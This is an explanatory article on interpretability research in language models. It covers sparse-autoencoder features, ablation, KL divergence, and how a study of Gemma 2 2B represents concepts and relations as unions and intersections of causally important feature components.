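# Representing a concept or relation in a language model as a union of several causally important components

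## Features, ablation and the prompts used to test them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Interpretability researchers try to work out how the network arrives at these predictions. Much of this work involves looking for the part of the network that carries a particular concept, such as the word "love", or a particular relation, such as "Spanish translation of". Sometimes one part accounts for what the model does. When none does, researchers can treat a union of several components that each affect the output as the representation. The main example is *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025; hereafter "the Gemma 2 study"), which examines Google's open model Gemma 2.

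### Layers, heads and neurons

Language models of this kind are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another only through this stream, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model of its family, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026).

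A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. If a prompt asks for the capital of China, some head has to move what the model has computed at the token "China" to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. Roughly, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds the result back along a fixed direction.

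Studying a language model by noting what each neuron responds to works badly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. A network that uses such directions can represent more properties of a text than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, they cause interference, in which a property that is present looks like a faint trace of others that are absent.

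*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses three properties in a plane to show why storing more properties than dimensions can cause little interference. Suppose the three properties have directions at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first is present, with strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1 and measuring along the other two gives −½ each. A function that sets negative numbers to zero (a ReLU, the standard non-linear step in such networks) removes the two false readings, so the three properties fit into two dimensions with no loss. But if all three are present in equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and that state can't be distinguished from one where none is present. The method therefore works only when properties seldom occur together. The toy networks of 2022 showed the same pattern. When a network had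 to fit five properties into two dimensions, it stored only the two most important as long as all five were common, and began to store extra ones as they became rarer. Language suits this arrangement because most of the things a sentence could be about are absent from any given sentence.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Two properties can lie along perpendicular directions that run at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both properties, even though the directions don't overlap. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a real language model. Either way, the practical lesson is to look for directions rather than individual neurons.

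### Sparse autoencoders and their features

If the directions outnumber the dimensions, a classical method such as principal component analysis cannot find them all, because it returns at most one direction per dimension. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no such limit. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ from the language model as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

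$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a constant vector, which gives one number for each entry on the list. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. In the Gemma Scope SAEs it is a JumpReLU: every entry has its own learned threshold, and a number passes unchanged if it is above the threshold and becomes zero if it is not. The decoder multiplies each surviving number by a direction of its own, a column $d_i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds everything up, so that

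$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Training reduces both the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the number of non-zero entries in $f(x)$. Having fewer non-zero entries makes the autoencoder sparse.

A feature is one of these learned directions $d_i$ together with its activation $f_i(x)$ on a given token. The feature fires when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. Lieberum and colleagues call these features "latents" and keep "feature" for the properties that the language model itself may be using, which may not match the latents. They trained SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs in the Gemma 2 study have 16,384 features per layer, about seven for every dimension of the residual stream.

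Features differ greatly in activation density, the share of tokens in a large collection of text on which a feature is active. A feature with a density of 0.3 is unlikely to be about a specific concept such as love or China. Deng, Hu and their co-workers kept only features with a density of 0.01 or less.

Neuronpedia, a public website, labels features with short descriptions that another language model wrote after seeing texts on which they fire. These labels are weak evidence of which features represent a concept. In the Gemma 2 study, none of the groups of features found using prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, and some of the groups for "beautiful" contained features supposedly about Scotland. More generally, a feature can have a plausible description even if the model doesn't use it. In a control experiment reported by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues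 trained SAEs while freezing some of their weights at random starting values, or holding them close to those values. On a test of how well a verbal description predicts when a feature fires, these SAEs scored 0.87 and properly trained ones scored 0.90.

### Taking a feature out

Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a feature. A researcher removes the feature's contribution while the model processes a prompt, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and checks whether the prediction changes. Researchers can ablate any unit, meaning any single element of the model. To ablate a neuron or an attention head, they replace its output with zero or with its average output over many texts.

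With an SAE feature the simplest method is zeroing. The encoder computes all the activations, the researcher sets $f_i$ to zero, and the decoder builds the vector that goes on to the next layer. A second method, directional ablation, does without the encoder. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, a different team from the one behind the Gemma 2 study, subtract from $x$ its projection on the feature's direction:

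$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x ,$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the direction $d$ scaled to length 1.

Zeroing a feature and projecting out its direction give different results whenever features overlap. Suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the stream contains A with activation 2 and B with activation 1, which adds up to (2.6, 0.8). Zeroing A leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is B's contribution. Projecting out A's direction leaves (0, 0.8), because it also removes the part of B that lies along that direction. Projection therefore changes the vector even on tokens where only B is active. It removes a direction more thoroughly than zeroing does but is less precise at removing a feature, and this difference can matter in a model with many almost-perpendicular directions.

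Zeroing has a cost of its own. An SAE never reproduces its input exactly, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, study what is missing, the reconstruction error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. When a researcher zeroes feature $i$ and puts the decoder's output in place of the original activations, the next layer receives

$$\hat{x} - f_i\,d_i = x - \varepsilon - f_i\,d_i .$$

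The ablation removes two things when it was meant to remove only one. In the Gemma 2 study, the substitution happens at every layer, so each SAE after the first also works on an input that earlier substitutions have altered.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced SAEs for language models, reported that replacing a layer's activations with their reconstruction loses information even when no feature is ablated. Lieberum and colleagues found that the model's predictions worsened more with SAEs on the residual stream than with SAEs on the output of a single attention or MLP block. Their explanation is that one block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error overall, whereas all the information later layers receive from earlier ones passes through the stream.

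The error is also partly systematic. Engels and colleagues used a linear map to predict a good part of it from $x$, with an $R^2$ between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the SAE, and found that larger SAEs mostly fail on the same passages as smaller ones. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the next larger model, their fitted curve levels off at roughly 19% of the variance unexplained as the number of SAE features grows. That figure extrapolates beyond any SAE they measured, but it suggests that making SAEs wider will not by itself eliminate the error.

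If the SAE's reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is not corrected for, it accounts for some of the apparent effect of ablating a feature. One correction is to add $\varepsilon$ back after the edit, so that the next layer receives $x - f_i d_i$. Another is to compare the ablated run with a run that has the SAE in place and every feature intact, rather than with the untouched model. Comparisons among features on the same prompt are probably less affected, because the error is present whichever feature is ablated.

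### Measuring how far the prediction moved

The output of the model is a whole list of probabilities, and an experiment with thousands of possible ablations needs a single number for the change. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ before the ablation and $Q(t)$ the probability after it,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)} .$$

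Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, and ablation changes their probabilities from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). The first term of the divergence is 0.8 × ln 4, about 1.11, and the second is 0.2 × ln ¼, about −0.28. Their sum is 0.83 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the ablation changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

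KL divergence measures how much an ablation changes a model's prediction, but not which tokens gain or lose probability. Suppose a model that should translate "love" into Spanish gives 0.8 to *amor*, 0.1 to *rojo* ("red") and 0.1 to the English word *love*. An ablation that swaps the first two probabilities and one that swaps the first and third both produce a KL divergence of 1.46 nats. After the first, the model still answers in Spanish but with the wrong word. After the second, it has the right concept but no longer translates it. A high KL divergence is therefore a good reason to examine a feature, but finding out what the feature contributes requires reading the tokens whose probabilities changed.

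### A concept and a relation in one prompt

To find the features behind a translation, Deng, Hu and their co-workers gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt close to that imaginary example. It contained three solved cases, the Spanish words for "sing", "he" and "bird", followed by the unfinished sentence *The Spanish word for "love" is*. The model gave *Amor* a probability of 41% and *amor* 19%, and the next most likely words were the verb forms *Amo* and *amo*. In some later tests, they asked for the same translation in a plain question without solved cases, to see whether their findings held for a different wording.

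The prompt combines a concept, which is what it asks about (here the word "love"), with a relation, which is what it asks for (here the translation into Spanish). The answer depends on both. Asking for "love" in German or French would change it to *Liebe* or *amour*, and asking for "dog" or "red" in Spanish would change it to *perro* or *rojo*. Such prompts are therefore useful for testing by ablation whether a set of features carries the concept or the relation. If a set carries only the concept, removing it should leave the model producing Spanish words unrelated to love. If another set carries the relation, the model should still represent "love" after that set is removed, but no longer translate it into Spanish.

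Eleven English words and three languages give 33 such pairs. The study has two other tasks of the same form. One covers the capital, currency and main language of ten countries. The other applies five operations, such as forming the past tense or finding an antonym, to eight English verbs. Gemma 2 2B answered all the prompts correctly without ablation, so a wrong answer after an ablation does not reflect a gap in its knowledge.

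The prompt does not show which features represent love and which represent Spanish. Many of the features that fire on it concern neither, such as features for quotation marks or for the rhythm of a repeated sentence. An SAE may also have split a concept into several narrower features, or let one feature absorb part of what another represents. For the country prompts, the researchers could use single components, which are groups of connected features from several layers that fire together. Ablating one component on a question about China's capital made the model name the capitals of other countries. The same method failed for the translated words and the verbs. This leaves open what should count as the model's representation of "love", since no single feature or component stands for it.

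## What a union of components is

Single components failed for the translated words and the verbs, so for these Deng and colleagues represented each concept and each relation by a union of several components. Other papers use the word "union" and the same symbols for different operations.

### Features, components and unions as sets

Two numbers identify a feature in the Gemma 2 study: its layer $\ell$ and its place $i$ on that layer's list. A component is a set of such pairs $(\ell, i)$. Suppose a prompt $p$ yields the components $C_1(p), \dots, C_n(p)$, and let $J(p)$ be the ones that look relevant and whose ablation has a large effect on the output. Their union is

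$$U(p) = \bigcup_{j \in J(p)} C_j(p).$$

A feature belongs to $U(p)$ if it belongs to at least one of the chosen components. The union does not record which component a feature came from. Ablating the union means setting all its features to zero in the same forward pass.

Take an invented example in which two prompts ask for "love" in Spanish and in French, and two components matter on each.

| | Spanish prompt | French prompt |
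|---|---|---|
| Component A | the word "love", affection | the word "love", affection |
| Component B | romance, weddings, Spanish song titles | romance, weddings, French film titles |
| Union of A and B | the word "love", affection, romance, weddings, Spanish song titles | the word "love", affection, romance, weddings, French film titles |

Component A alone misses romance and weddings. The union has them, but it also picks up Spanish song titles, which have more to do with this prompt than with love. Keeping only the features that both unions share leaves the word "love", affection, romance and weddings. This is the intersection across prompts. For a concept $c$ it runs over the relations $r$:

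$$K(c) = \bigcap_{r} U(c, r).$$

For a relation such as Spanish translation, it runs over the concepts instead.

The union adds coverage, and the intersection removes features peculiar to one prompt. But intersecting can drop a feature that really is about love if it is missing from a single prompt's union, which becomes more likely with every prompt added. It can also keep an unrelated feature that all the prompts share. For example, the translation prompts all put the word in quotation marks, so a feature for quotation marks would remain if it were in every union. A comparison with prompts about "dog" would show that this feature isn't specific to love.

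The order of pooling and intersecting matters too. Suppose the Romance feature belongs to component A on the Spanish prompt and to component B on the French one. Intersecting each component's features across the two prompts before pooling loses the feature, but pooling the components' features within each prompt first keeps it.

### Pooling, OR and AND

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of inputs rather than the sets of features discussed so far. It defines a concept as the set of inputs to which the concept applies, and $N_i$ as the set of inputs on which feature $i$ fires. For two features, the OR, $N_1 \cup N_2$, contains the inputs on which at least one fires, and the AND, $N_1 \cap N_2$, contains those on which both fire.

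One of their toy examples has five tokens that belong to a concept and three that don't. Feature *b* fires on four of the five and on one token outside the concept. Feature *c* fires on a different four of the five and on no others. The OR of *b* and *c* contains all five concept tokens plus the one outside it, while the AND contains only three of the concept tokens, even though both use the same pool {*b*, *c*}. Adding a feature to a pool can only enlarge the OR and shrink the AND.

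Jointly ablating a union of features follows the OR: it can affect any input where at least one of the features fires. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing on a token where it was already zero, so, leaving aside the SAE's reconstruction error, the ablation has no effect on inputs where none of the features fires. Each feature added to the union therefore widens the range of texts that the ablation can disturb, even if the AND of the features would identify the concept very precisely.

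The OR is also the natural reading when an SAE has split a broad feature into narrow ones that seldom fire together, because their union recovers the concept while their intersection is almost empty. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem with intersections in real SAEs. They took 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and, for each letter of the alphabet, intersected all the features that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The intersection covered less than 70% of the letter's tokens in 84% of cases with one SAE design and 99% with another.

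In research on circuits, the subnetworks behind particular behaviours, taking a union means pooling the components of separate circuits. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) represent a circuit as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each network node that matters to the task. The union of two circuits has a one wherever either circuit does. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), the union circuit for a calculation such as (61 − 45) × 45 combines the circuits for subtraction and multiplication. This union roughly approximated the circuit for the whole calculation but missed much of it. The two shared 69 of their top 100 elements, but only 470 of their top 1,000.

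### Which concepts a set of features can isolate

Zhang and colleagues worked out when an AND of features can single out a concept exactly. Their theorems cover ReLU features, which fire when a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$ exceeds some threshold, so each feature fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of the JumpReLU features of Gemma Scope, which differ only in where the threshold lies.

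In two dimensions the boundary is a straight line. Suppose a sheet of paper has a cluster of points in the middle and four more clusters around it, to the right, to the left, above and below. One vertical line separates the right-hand cluster from the others. No single line separates the central cluster, because any line with the whole centre on one side also has at least part of a neighbour on that side. Four lines are enough. One feature fires on everything to the left of a line between the central and right-hand clusters, and three more features have boundaries placed the same way on the other sides. Each feature fires on four of the five clusters and so looks polysemantic, but only the central cluster activates all four features.

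The general conditions use the convex hull, which in the plane is the shape of a rubber band stretched around a set of points. Let $C$ be the concept and $D$ all the inputs outside it, and let a bar mean that a set includes its boundary. One feature can isolate $C$ if and only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing ,$$

and a finite number of features can do so if and only if

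$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing .$$

For one feature to represent a concept, the convex hull of the concept's points must not touch the convex hull of all other points. With an AND of several features, it is enough that none of the other points lies inside the concept's hull or touches it. A feature that fires on two points also fires on every point between them, so any AND that contains the concept contains its whole hull, including any other points inside. Conversely, for each point outside the hull, some flat boundary separates it from the concept, and Zhang and colleagues prove that finitely many boundaries are enough to exclude all the other points.

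The four outer clusters can also be treated as a single concept. Because they surround the central cluster, no AND can isolate them, however many features it uses. An OR can, with one feature for each outer cluster. These four features would also make a good union to ablate, because none of them fires on the central cluster. The four features that bound the central cluster would make a bad one, because each also fires on three of the outer clusters, so zeroing them would disturb all five clusters.

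The theorems describe what freely chosen features could do, but training may not find those features. The theorems also apply only within a single SAE, where all features take the same vector as input, whereas a component in the Gemma 2 study can span many layers.

Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on points in the plane that formed eight separate clusters, to see which features training finds. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of the concept that a set contains with the share of the set that belongs to the concept, and equals 1 for a perfect match. In the best of ten training runs, one feature scored 0.405 for a surrounded cluster, and the AND of seven scored 0.887. A cluster at the edge should need only one feature, and in some SAEs one was enough. In another SAE, the best single feature for the same edge cluster scored 0.475, and three together scored 0.996.

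A concept can thus need several features because of the SAE rather than because of the concept itself. Results on photographs and Yelp reviews also suggest this. In ReLU SAEs, 13 of 15 concepts scored best with more than one feature. But when the comparison included Top-K SAEs, in which only the $k$ strongest features can fire, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K feature. The failure of single components for "love" is therefore not enough to conclude that Gemma 2 itself stores the concept in pieces.

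Sets of features do have one clear advantage over single features, which is their number. If every concept gets its own set of at most $k$ features out of $d$, the number of concepts is at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{d}{j}.$$

If a concept can use at most two of the 16,384 features in one layer, there are 16,384 single features and 134,209,536 pairs, or about 134 million possible sets. Allowing three features per concept raises the total to roughly 733 billion. Many of these sets are useless, because two features that never fire together have an empty AND, and different pairs can pick out the same inputs.

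Even features that often fire together need not have a combined meaning. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of Gemma features that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance, and asked a language model to describe the tokens on which both fired. The description fitted well, with an F1 above 0.7, for 31% of the pairs. In one of these pairs, a feature for forms of "add" and a feature for verbs of sorting and arranging both fired on verbs for adding, inserting and deleting.

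### Weighted combinations and single directions

A feature is either in a union or out of it. Researchers in image recognition had earlier tried a graded version, in which some units count for more than others. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, studied mainly AlexNet, an image classifier built from filters, units that each respond to one kind of pattern anywhere in an image. They used over 60,000 images with human labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For 682 of these concepts the labels included outlines. The task was to predict, for each point in an image, whether it belonged to the concept, using the rule

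$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}[A_k > T_k]\Big) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here $A_k$ is the activation of filter $k$ at that point, $T_k$ is a threshold that the filter exceeds only 0.5% of the time, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1 that exceeds ½ exactly when the sum is positive. Training adjusted the weights $w_k$ to make the predictions match the outlines.

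Choosing one filter is the special case where its weight is 1 and the others are 0. Giving several filters a weight of 1 yields their OR, because any one of them being active makes the sum positive. Learned weights can do more than either because they can be negative, which lets a filter count as evidence against the concept.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of filters outlined 75.7% of concepts at least as well as the best single filter did. On the easier task of deciding whether a concept appeared in the image, it did at least as well for 88.1%. Many of the failures seem to come from a shortage of data. Of the 133 concepts that failed on the easier task, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and the weights overfitted. The best number of filters for outlining depended on the kind of concept. It was 8 for materials and object parts, 16 for whole objects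 and 128 for colours. Many filters also contributed to several concepts, such as one that fired on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

The weights give each concept a vector, which let Fong and Vedaldi measure how similarly the network represents two concepts. The nearest neighbour of "dog" was "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81. With unweighted sets of features, they could only have counted shared members. However, a large weight shows only that a filter helps predict a human label. An ablation experiment tests whether AlexNet uses the filter for that purpose.

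In a language model, a weighted sum of feature directions, $v = \sum_i w_i d_i$, is a single direction, and removing it has a different effect from removing the features themselves. Suppose features A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the activations 2 and 1, so together they contribute (2, 1). Zeroing both activations leaves (0, 0), but projecting out the direction halfway between A and B leaves (0.5, −0.5), because this removes only one mixture of the two features. If a union spans several layers, removing even the best single direction in one layer leaves the features in the other layers in place.

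### When a set counts as a representation

A large causal effect is not enough to show that a set of components represents a concept. By causal effect alone, all 425,984 features in Gemma 2 2B's 26 SAEs would together be an excellent candidate for the representation of "love". Ablating them would change the answer to the Spanish question, because the decoders would output the same constant vectors whatever the prompt and the model could not answer anything. In a less extreme case, Deng and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that ablating high-density features made the output incoherent, though nobody would say those features represent a particular word.

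A large effect is therefore not enough, and cases like these suggest three requirements: coverage, minimality and specificity.

A set of components has coverage if ablating it removes the concept wherever the model would otherwise have used it. For "love", this means removing it in French and German as well as Spanish, whether or not solved examples come before the question. The remaining features must be unable to supply the concept, so a high KL divergence alone doesn't establish coverage.

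Minimality means that the set has no unnecessary members. If a researcher adds a feature for chess openings to a set with coverage, the set still removes "love" and harms few other abilities, but the new feature is unnecessary. The requirement can be stricter or looser, depending on which removals a researcher tries. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show this for circuits with a small network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should output $x_2$. The network combines its nodes by XOR, an operation in which two equal bits cancel. Node $v_1$ carries $x_2$, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ both carry $x_1$.

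The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the right output, because the two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing any one node breaks it, so every member appears to be necessary. Yet removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which is correct by itself. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality:

- A *quasi-minimal* set has at least one member whose removal breaks it.
- In a *locally minimal* set, removing any one member does so, as with $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$.
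- In a *subset-minimal* set, removing any group of members does so. An example is $\{v_2, v_4\}$, where $v_4$ carries $x_1$ XOR $x_2$.
- A *cardinally minimal* set is the smallest that works at all, here $\{v_1\}$.

The same grades apply to a union if a set "works" when ablating it removes the concept. Dropping features one at a time until no remaining feature can be dropped on its own produces only a locally minimal union. Checking every subset of 20 features would take over a million ablations. A minimal union also may not be unique, since $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_1\}$ are both subset-minimal and have no members in common.

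Specificity is how far ablating the set leaves unrelated abilities intact. A single feature required for producing any grammatical sentence could have coverage and be minimal, but it would still not represent "love". Adding components to increase coverage tends to reduce specificity, because ablating them together can disturb every input on which any of them fires. In the Gemma 2 study, specificity varied considerably between tasks.

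Mondorf and colleagues list faithfulness, minimality and completeness as the usual criteria for circuits. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on a task after everything outside it is removed, and complete if it contains every node needed to explain that behaviour. Completeness is close to coverage. None of the three criteria concerns how removing the circuit affects other tasks, which matters a great deal when researchers remove a union from a working model. Measuring this effect also requires deciding what counts as unrelated. If researchers ablate "love", chess is clearly unrelated, but it is less clear whether "adore" should remain intact.

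## How components were built and pooled in Gemma 2

Deng and colleagues look for components in one prompt at a time, using only the prompt, the model and a set of ready-made SAEs. A fixed procedure turns the prompt into a list of components, and the researchers then decide which of these represent the concept or relation.

### From a prompt to a list of components

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the prompt through Gemma 2 2B and record the activation of every SAE feature on every token.
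2. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
3. Compare each kept feature with each kept feature in the next layer. If their activations have a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of the prompt, draw an edge between them.
4. Delete all features with an activation density above 0.01, then any feature that has no edge left.
5. Divide the remaining features into connected components. Two features belong to the same component if a chain of edges leads from one to the other, whatever the direction of the edges.
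6. Ablate each component separately, and rank the components by the KL divergence this produces.

Keeping five features per token makes the search manageable. A 30-token prompt can contribute at most 150 features in each layer, or 3,900 of the 425,984 features across all 26 layers. But high-density features take up some of the five places before the procedure deletes them. The procedure therefore misses a feature specific to China that never ranks higher than sixth, even if all five features above it are too general to keep.

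The correlation is Pearson's. If two features have activations $a_t$ and $b_t$ on token $t$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ over the prompt, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2 \,\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}} .$$

Suppose a prompt has only four tokens, and compare feature A in layer 5 with three features in layer 6:

| Feature | *capital* | *of* | *China* | *is* | Correlation with A |
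|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (layer 5) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | |
| B (layer 6) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0.94 |
| C (layer 6) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.58 |
| D (layer 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −0.33 |

Every feature averages 2. A's differences from the average are −2, −2, 6 and −2, and B's are −2, −2, 4 and 0. Multiplying these token by token and summing gives 4 + 4 + 24 + 0 = 32. The squared differences add up to 48 for A and 24 for B, so the correlation is 32 / √(48 × 24), or about 0.94, and A and B get an edge. C also fires on "China", but it fires just as strongly on "capital", so its correlation with A is too low for an edge.

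Correlation does not depend on how strongly a feature fires, so multiplying all of B's activations by ten would leave it at 0.94. It also does not depend on what the features mean. Two features that fire only on "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, even if one is about Asian countries and the other about porcelain. On a short prompt, a threshold of 0.9 mostly tests whether two features fire on the same tokens. An edge also isn't evidence that the earlier feature causes the later one to fire.

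Feature D might also be about China. It fires on the last token, where the model makes its prediction, and an attention head could have moved information about China there. But its correlation with A is negative, so the procedure does not connect them. One concept can therefore end up in several components if the model represents it at several places in the prompt. Edges only join neighbouring layers, so a component can also break in two if one layer has no matching feature in its top five.

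The study counts a component as causal if ablating it changes the prediction systematically and much more than ablating the others does. It sets no fixed cut-off for the KL divergence. On most prompts, two or three components stood out. When "love" was translated into Spanish, French or German, the top three were always two components for the word and one for the language.

### Three tasks and two wordings

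The tasks contain 103 pairs of a concept and a relation:

| Task | Concepts | Relations | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | China, France, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Poland, Russia, Spain, UK, USA | capital, currency, main language | 30 |
| Word translation | beautiful, cat, dog, fish, good, here, learn, love, red, run, you | Spanish, French, German | 33 |
| Verb transformation | break, focus, hide, include, like, possess, sink, understand | synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form, first letter | 40 |

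Deng and colleagues used the few-shot prompts, which contain three solved examples, to find components. The examples were Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia in the country task, and "throw", "go" and "find" in the verb task. These examples make the task clear without an instruction and lead the model to answer in the next token.

They then tested the components by steering, which means ablating the components for what the prompt asks, amplifying those for something else, and checking whether the answer changes to match. For example, a question about China's capital should get the answer "Abuja" if the researchers ablate the China component and amplify the Nigeria one. They used the plain questions, called zero-shot prompts, with an instruction to answer directly in at most two words, or one word for the verbs. A component that had captured only the repetitive form of the few-shot prompts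 would probably fail this test.

The model could write up to five tokens, and its answer generally counted as correct if it included any entry on a list of accepted answers. Grammar didn't matter in the translation lists, because the researchers cared about meaning. *Amar*, *amor* and *amo* are all correct for "love", and *coureur* ("runner") is a correct French translation of "run". The lists for synonyms and antonyms are even looser. "Basin" and "destination" are accepted as synonyms of "sink", and "disarray" as an antonym of "possess". The researchers refined the lists during the work, after finding correct answers that had counted as wrong.

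Gemma 2 2B's perfect score without ablation measures what the model knows about capitals, but for synonyms and antonyms it also depends on how many answers the lists accept.

### Where one component was enough

The researchers first tried to choose components by reading Neuronpedia's descriptions of their features. For most of the country facts, the descriptions within a component shared a theme. But a keyword search would have missed the Spain components, whose descriptions never mentioned Spain. The descriptions for some translation-language components were about programming.

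Deng and colleagues take these mismatches as a sign that SAE features are somewhat polysemantic. How Neuronpedia produces its descriptions may also contribute. According to *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a visual tool for exploring the same SAEs, GPT-4o mini writes the descriptions from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they can miss what the feature responds to less strongly.

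For the country facts, the researchers instead ablated each component and read the words that replaced the right answer. They looked for components whose removal made the model answer as if either the country or the kind of fact in the question had changed, but not both. One component per country and one per kind of fact was enough.

These components hardly changed from prompt to prompt. The top China component from the capital prompt was identical to the one from the currency prompt, and the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few edges. The researchers defined each country's final component as the intersection across its three prompts, and each fact's final component as the intersection across the ten countries. Intersecting such similar sets removes little.

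### Where they pooled several

For the translated words and the verbs, where single components failed, the researchers used unions. The rules for building the final sets differ by task:

| Task | Within one prompt | Across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Country facts | one component | intersection |
| Word translation | union of components | intersection |
| Verb transformation | union of components | no intersection, a separate set for each pair |

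The number of components in a union varied, and a "union" in this study can be a single component. In the study's plots for "love", the word has two components and each language has one. For "hide", the verb has one component on each of the three prompts shown, while past tense has two, capitalisation three and first letter one. Sometimes, therefore, only the concept or only the relation needed pooling.

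For the translations, the researchers then intersected the sets across prompts, as they had for the countries. They did not do this for the verbs because steering worked best with the exact sets from each pair, although many verb components also seemed to stay the same across prompts. "Hide" therefore has five sets, one for each transformation, and past tense has eight. This makes the verb sets harder to interpret. The "hide" set from the past-tense prompt, for example, may contain features related to the past tense, since it was not compared with the sets from the other four prompts to remove them.

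Deng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that single components failed because these tasks may involve more complex composition than one component can capture. The procedure could also be responsible. It separates features that fire on different tokens, and a threshold of 0.9 may split a group that 0.8 would keep together. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number of features a concept needs can also depend on the SAE. Running the same prompts with a lower threshold, or with SAEs of another width, would show whether the two components for "love" stay separate. If they merged, the union would be rejoining features that the method had split.

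### Manual selection and a proposed rule

Components are extracted automatically, but a researcher has to select them by judging which look relevant, whether one is enough, and whether to intersect components across prompts. Deng and colleagues report that this was relatively simple and that the best choices varied with the task. They kept the tasks small partly because selecting components for many more concepts would take a lot of work.

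Manual selection also limits what the results can prove. The researchers chose the China component because removing it made the model name other countries' capitals, so that effect is not independent evidence that the component represents China. Steering with a new wording is a better test for the countries, because the component must produce a specific answer in a prompt that wasn't used to find it. It is a weaker test for the verbs, because the researchers used steering performance to decide how to build the verb sets.

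They propose an automatic rule to replace the manual choices in future work:

1. Extract the components for every prompt and sort them by the KL divergence that ablating them causes.
2. For each concept or relation, find the most impactful component or components that overlap among all its prompts.
3. Take the intersection of these.

The rule would not require anyone to read feature descriptions. For "love", it would compare the top components from the Spanish, French and German prompts. It should keep the two "love" components, which recur on all three, and drop the language components, which each appear on only one. For Spanish, it would compare the eleven Spanish prompts in the same way.

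The rule doesn't yet define "most impactful" or specify how much two components must overlap. It would also give each verb a single set for all five transformations, an approach the researchers abandoned because prompt-specific sets steered better. Because the rule compares only prompts that share a concept or a relation, it could keep a component common to every translation prompt, such as one for quotation marks.

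### The workshop version and Gemma 2 9B

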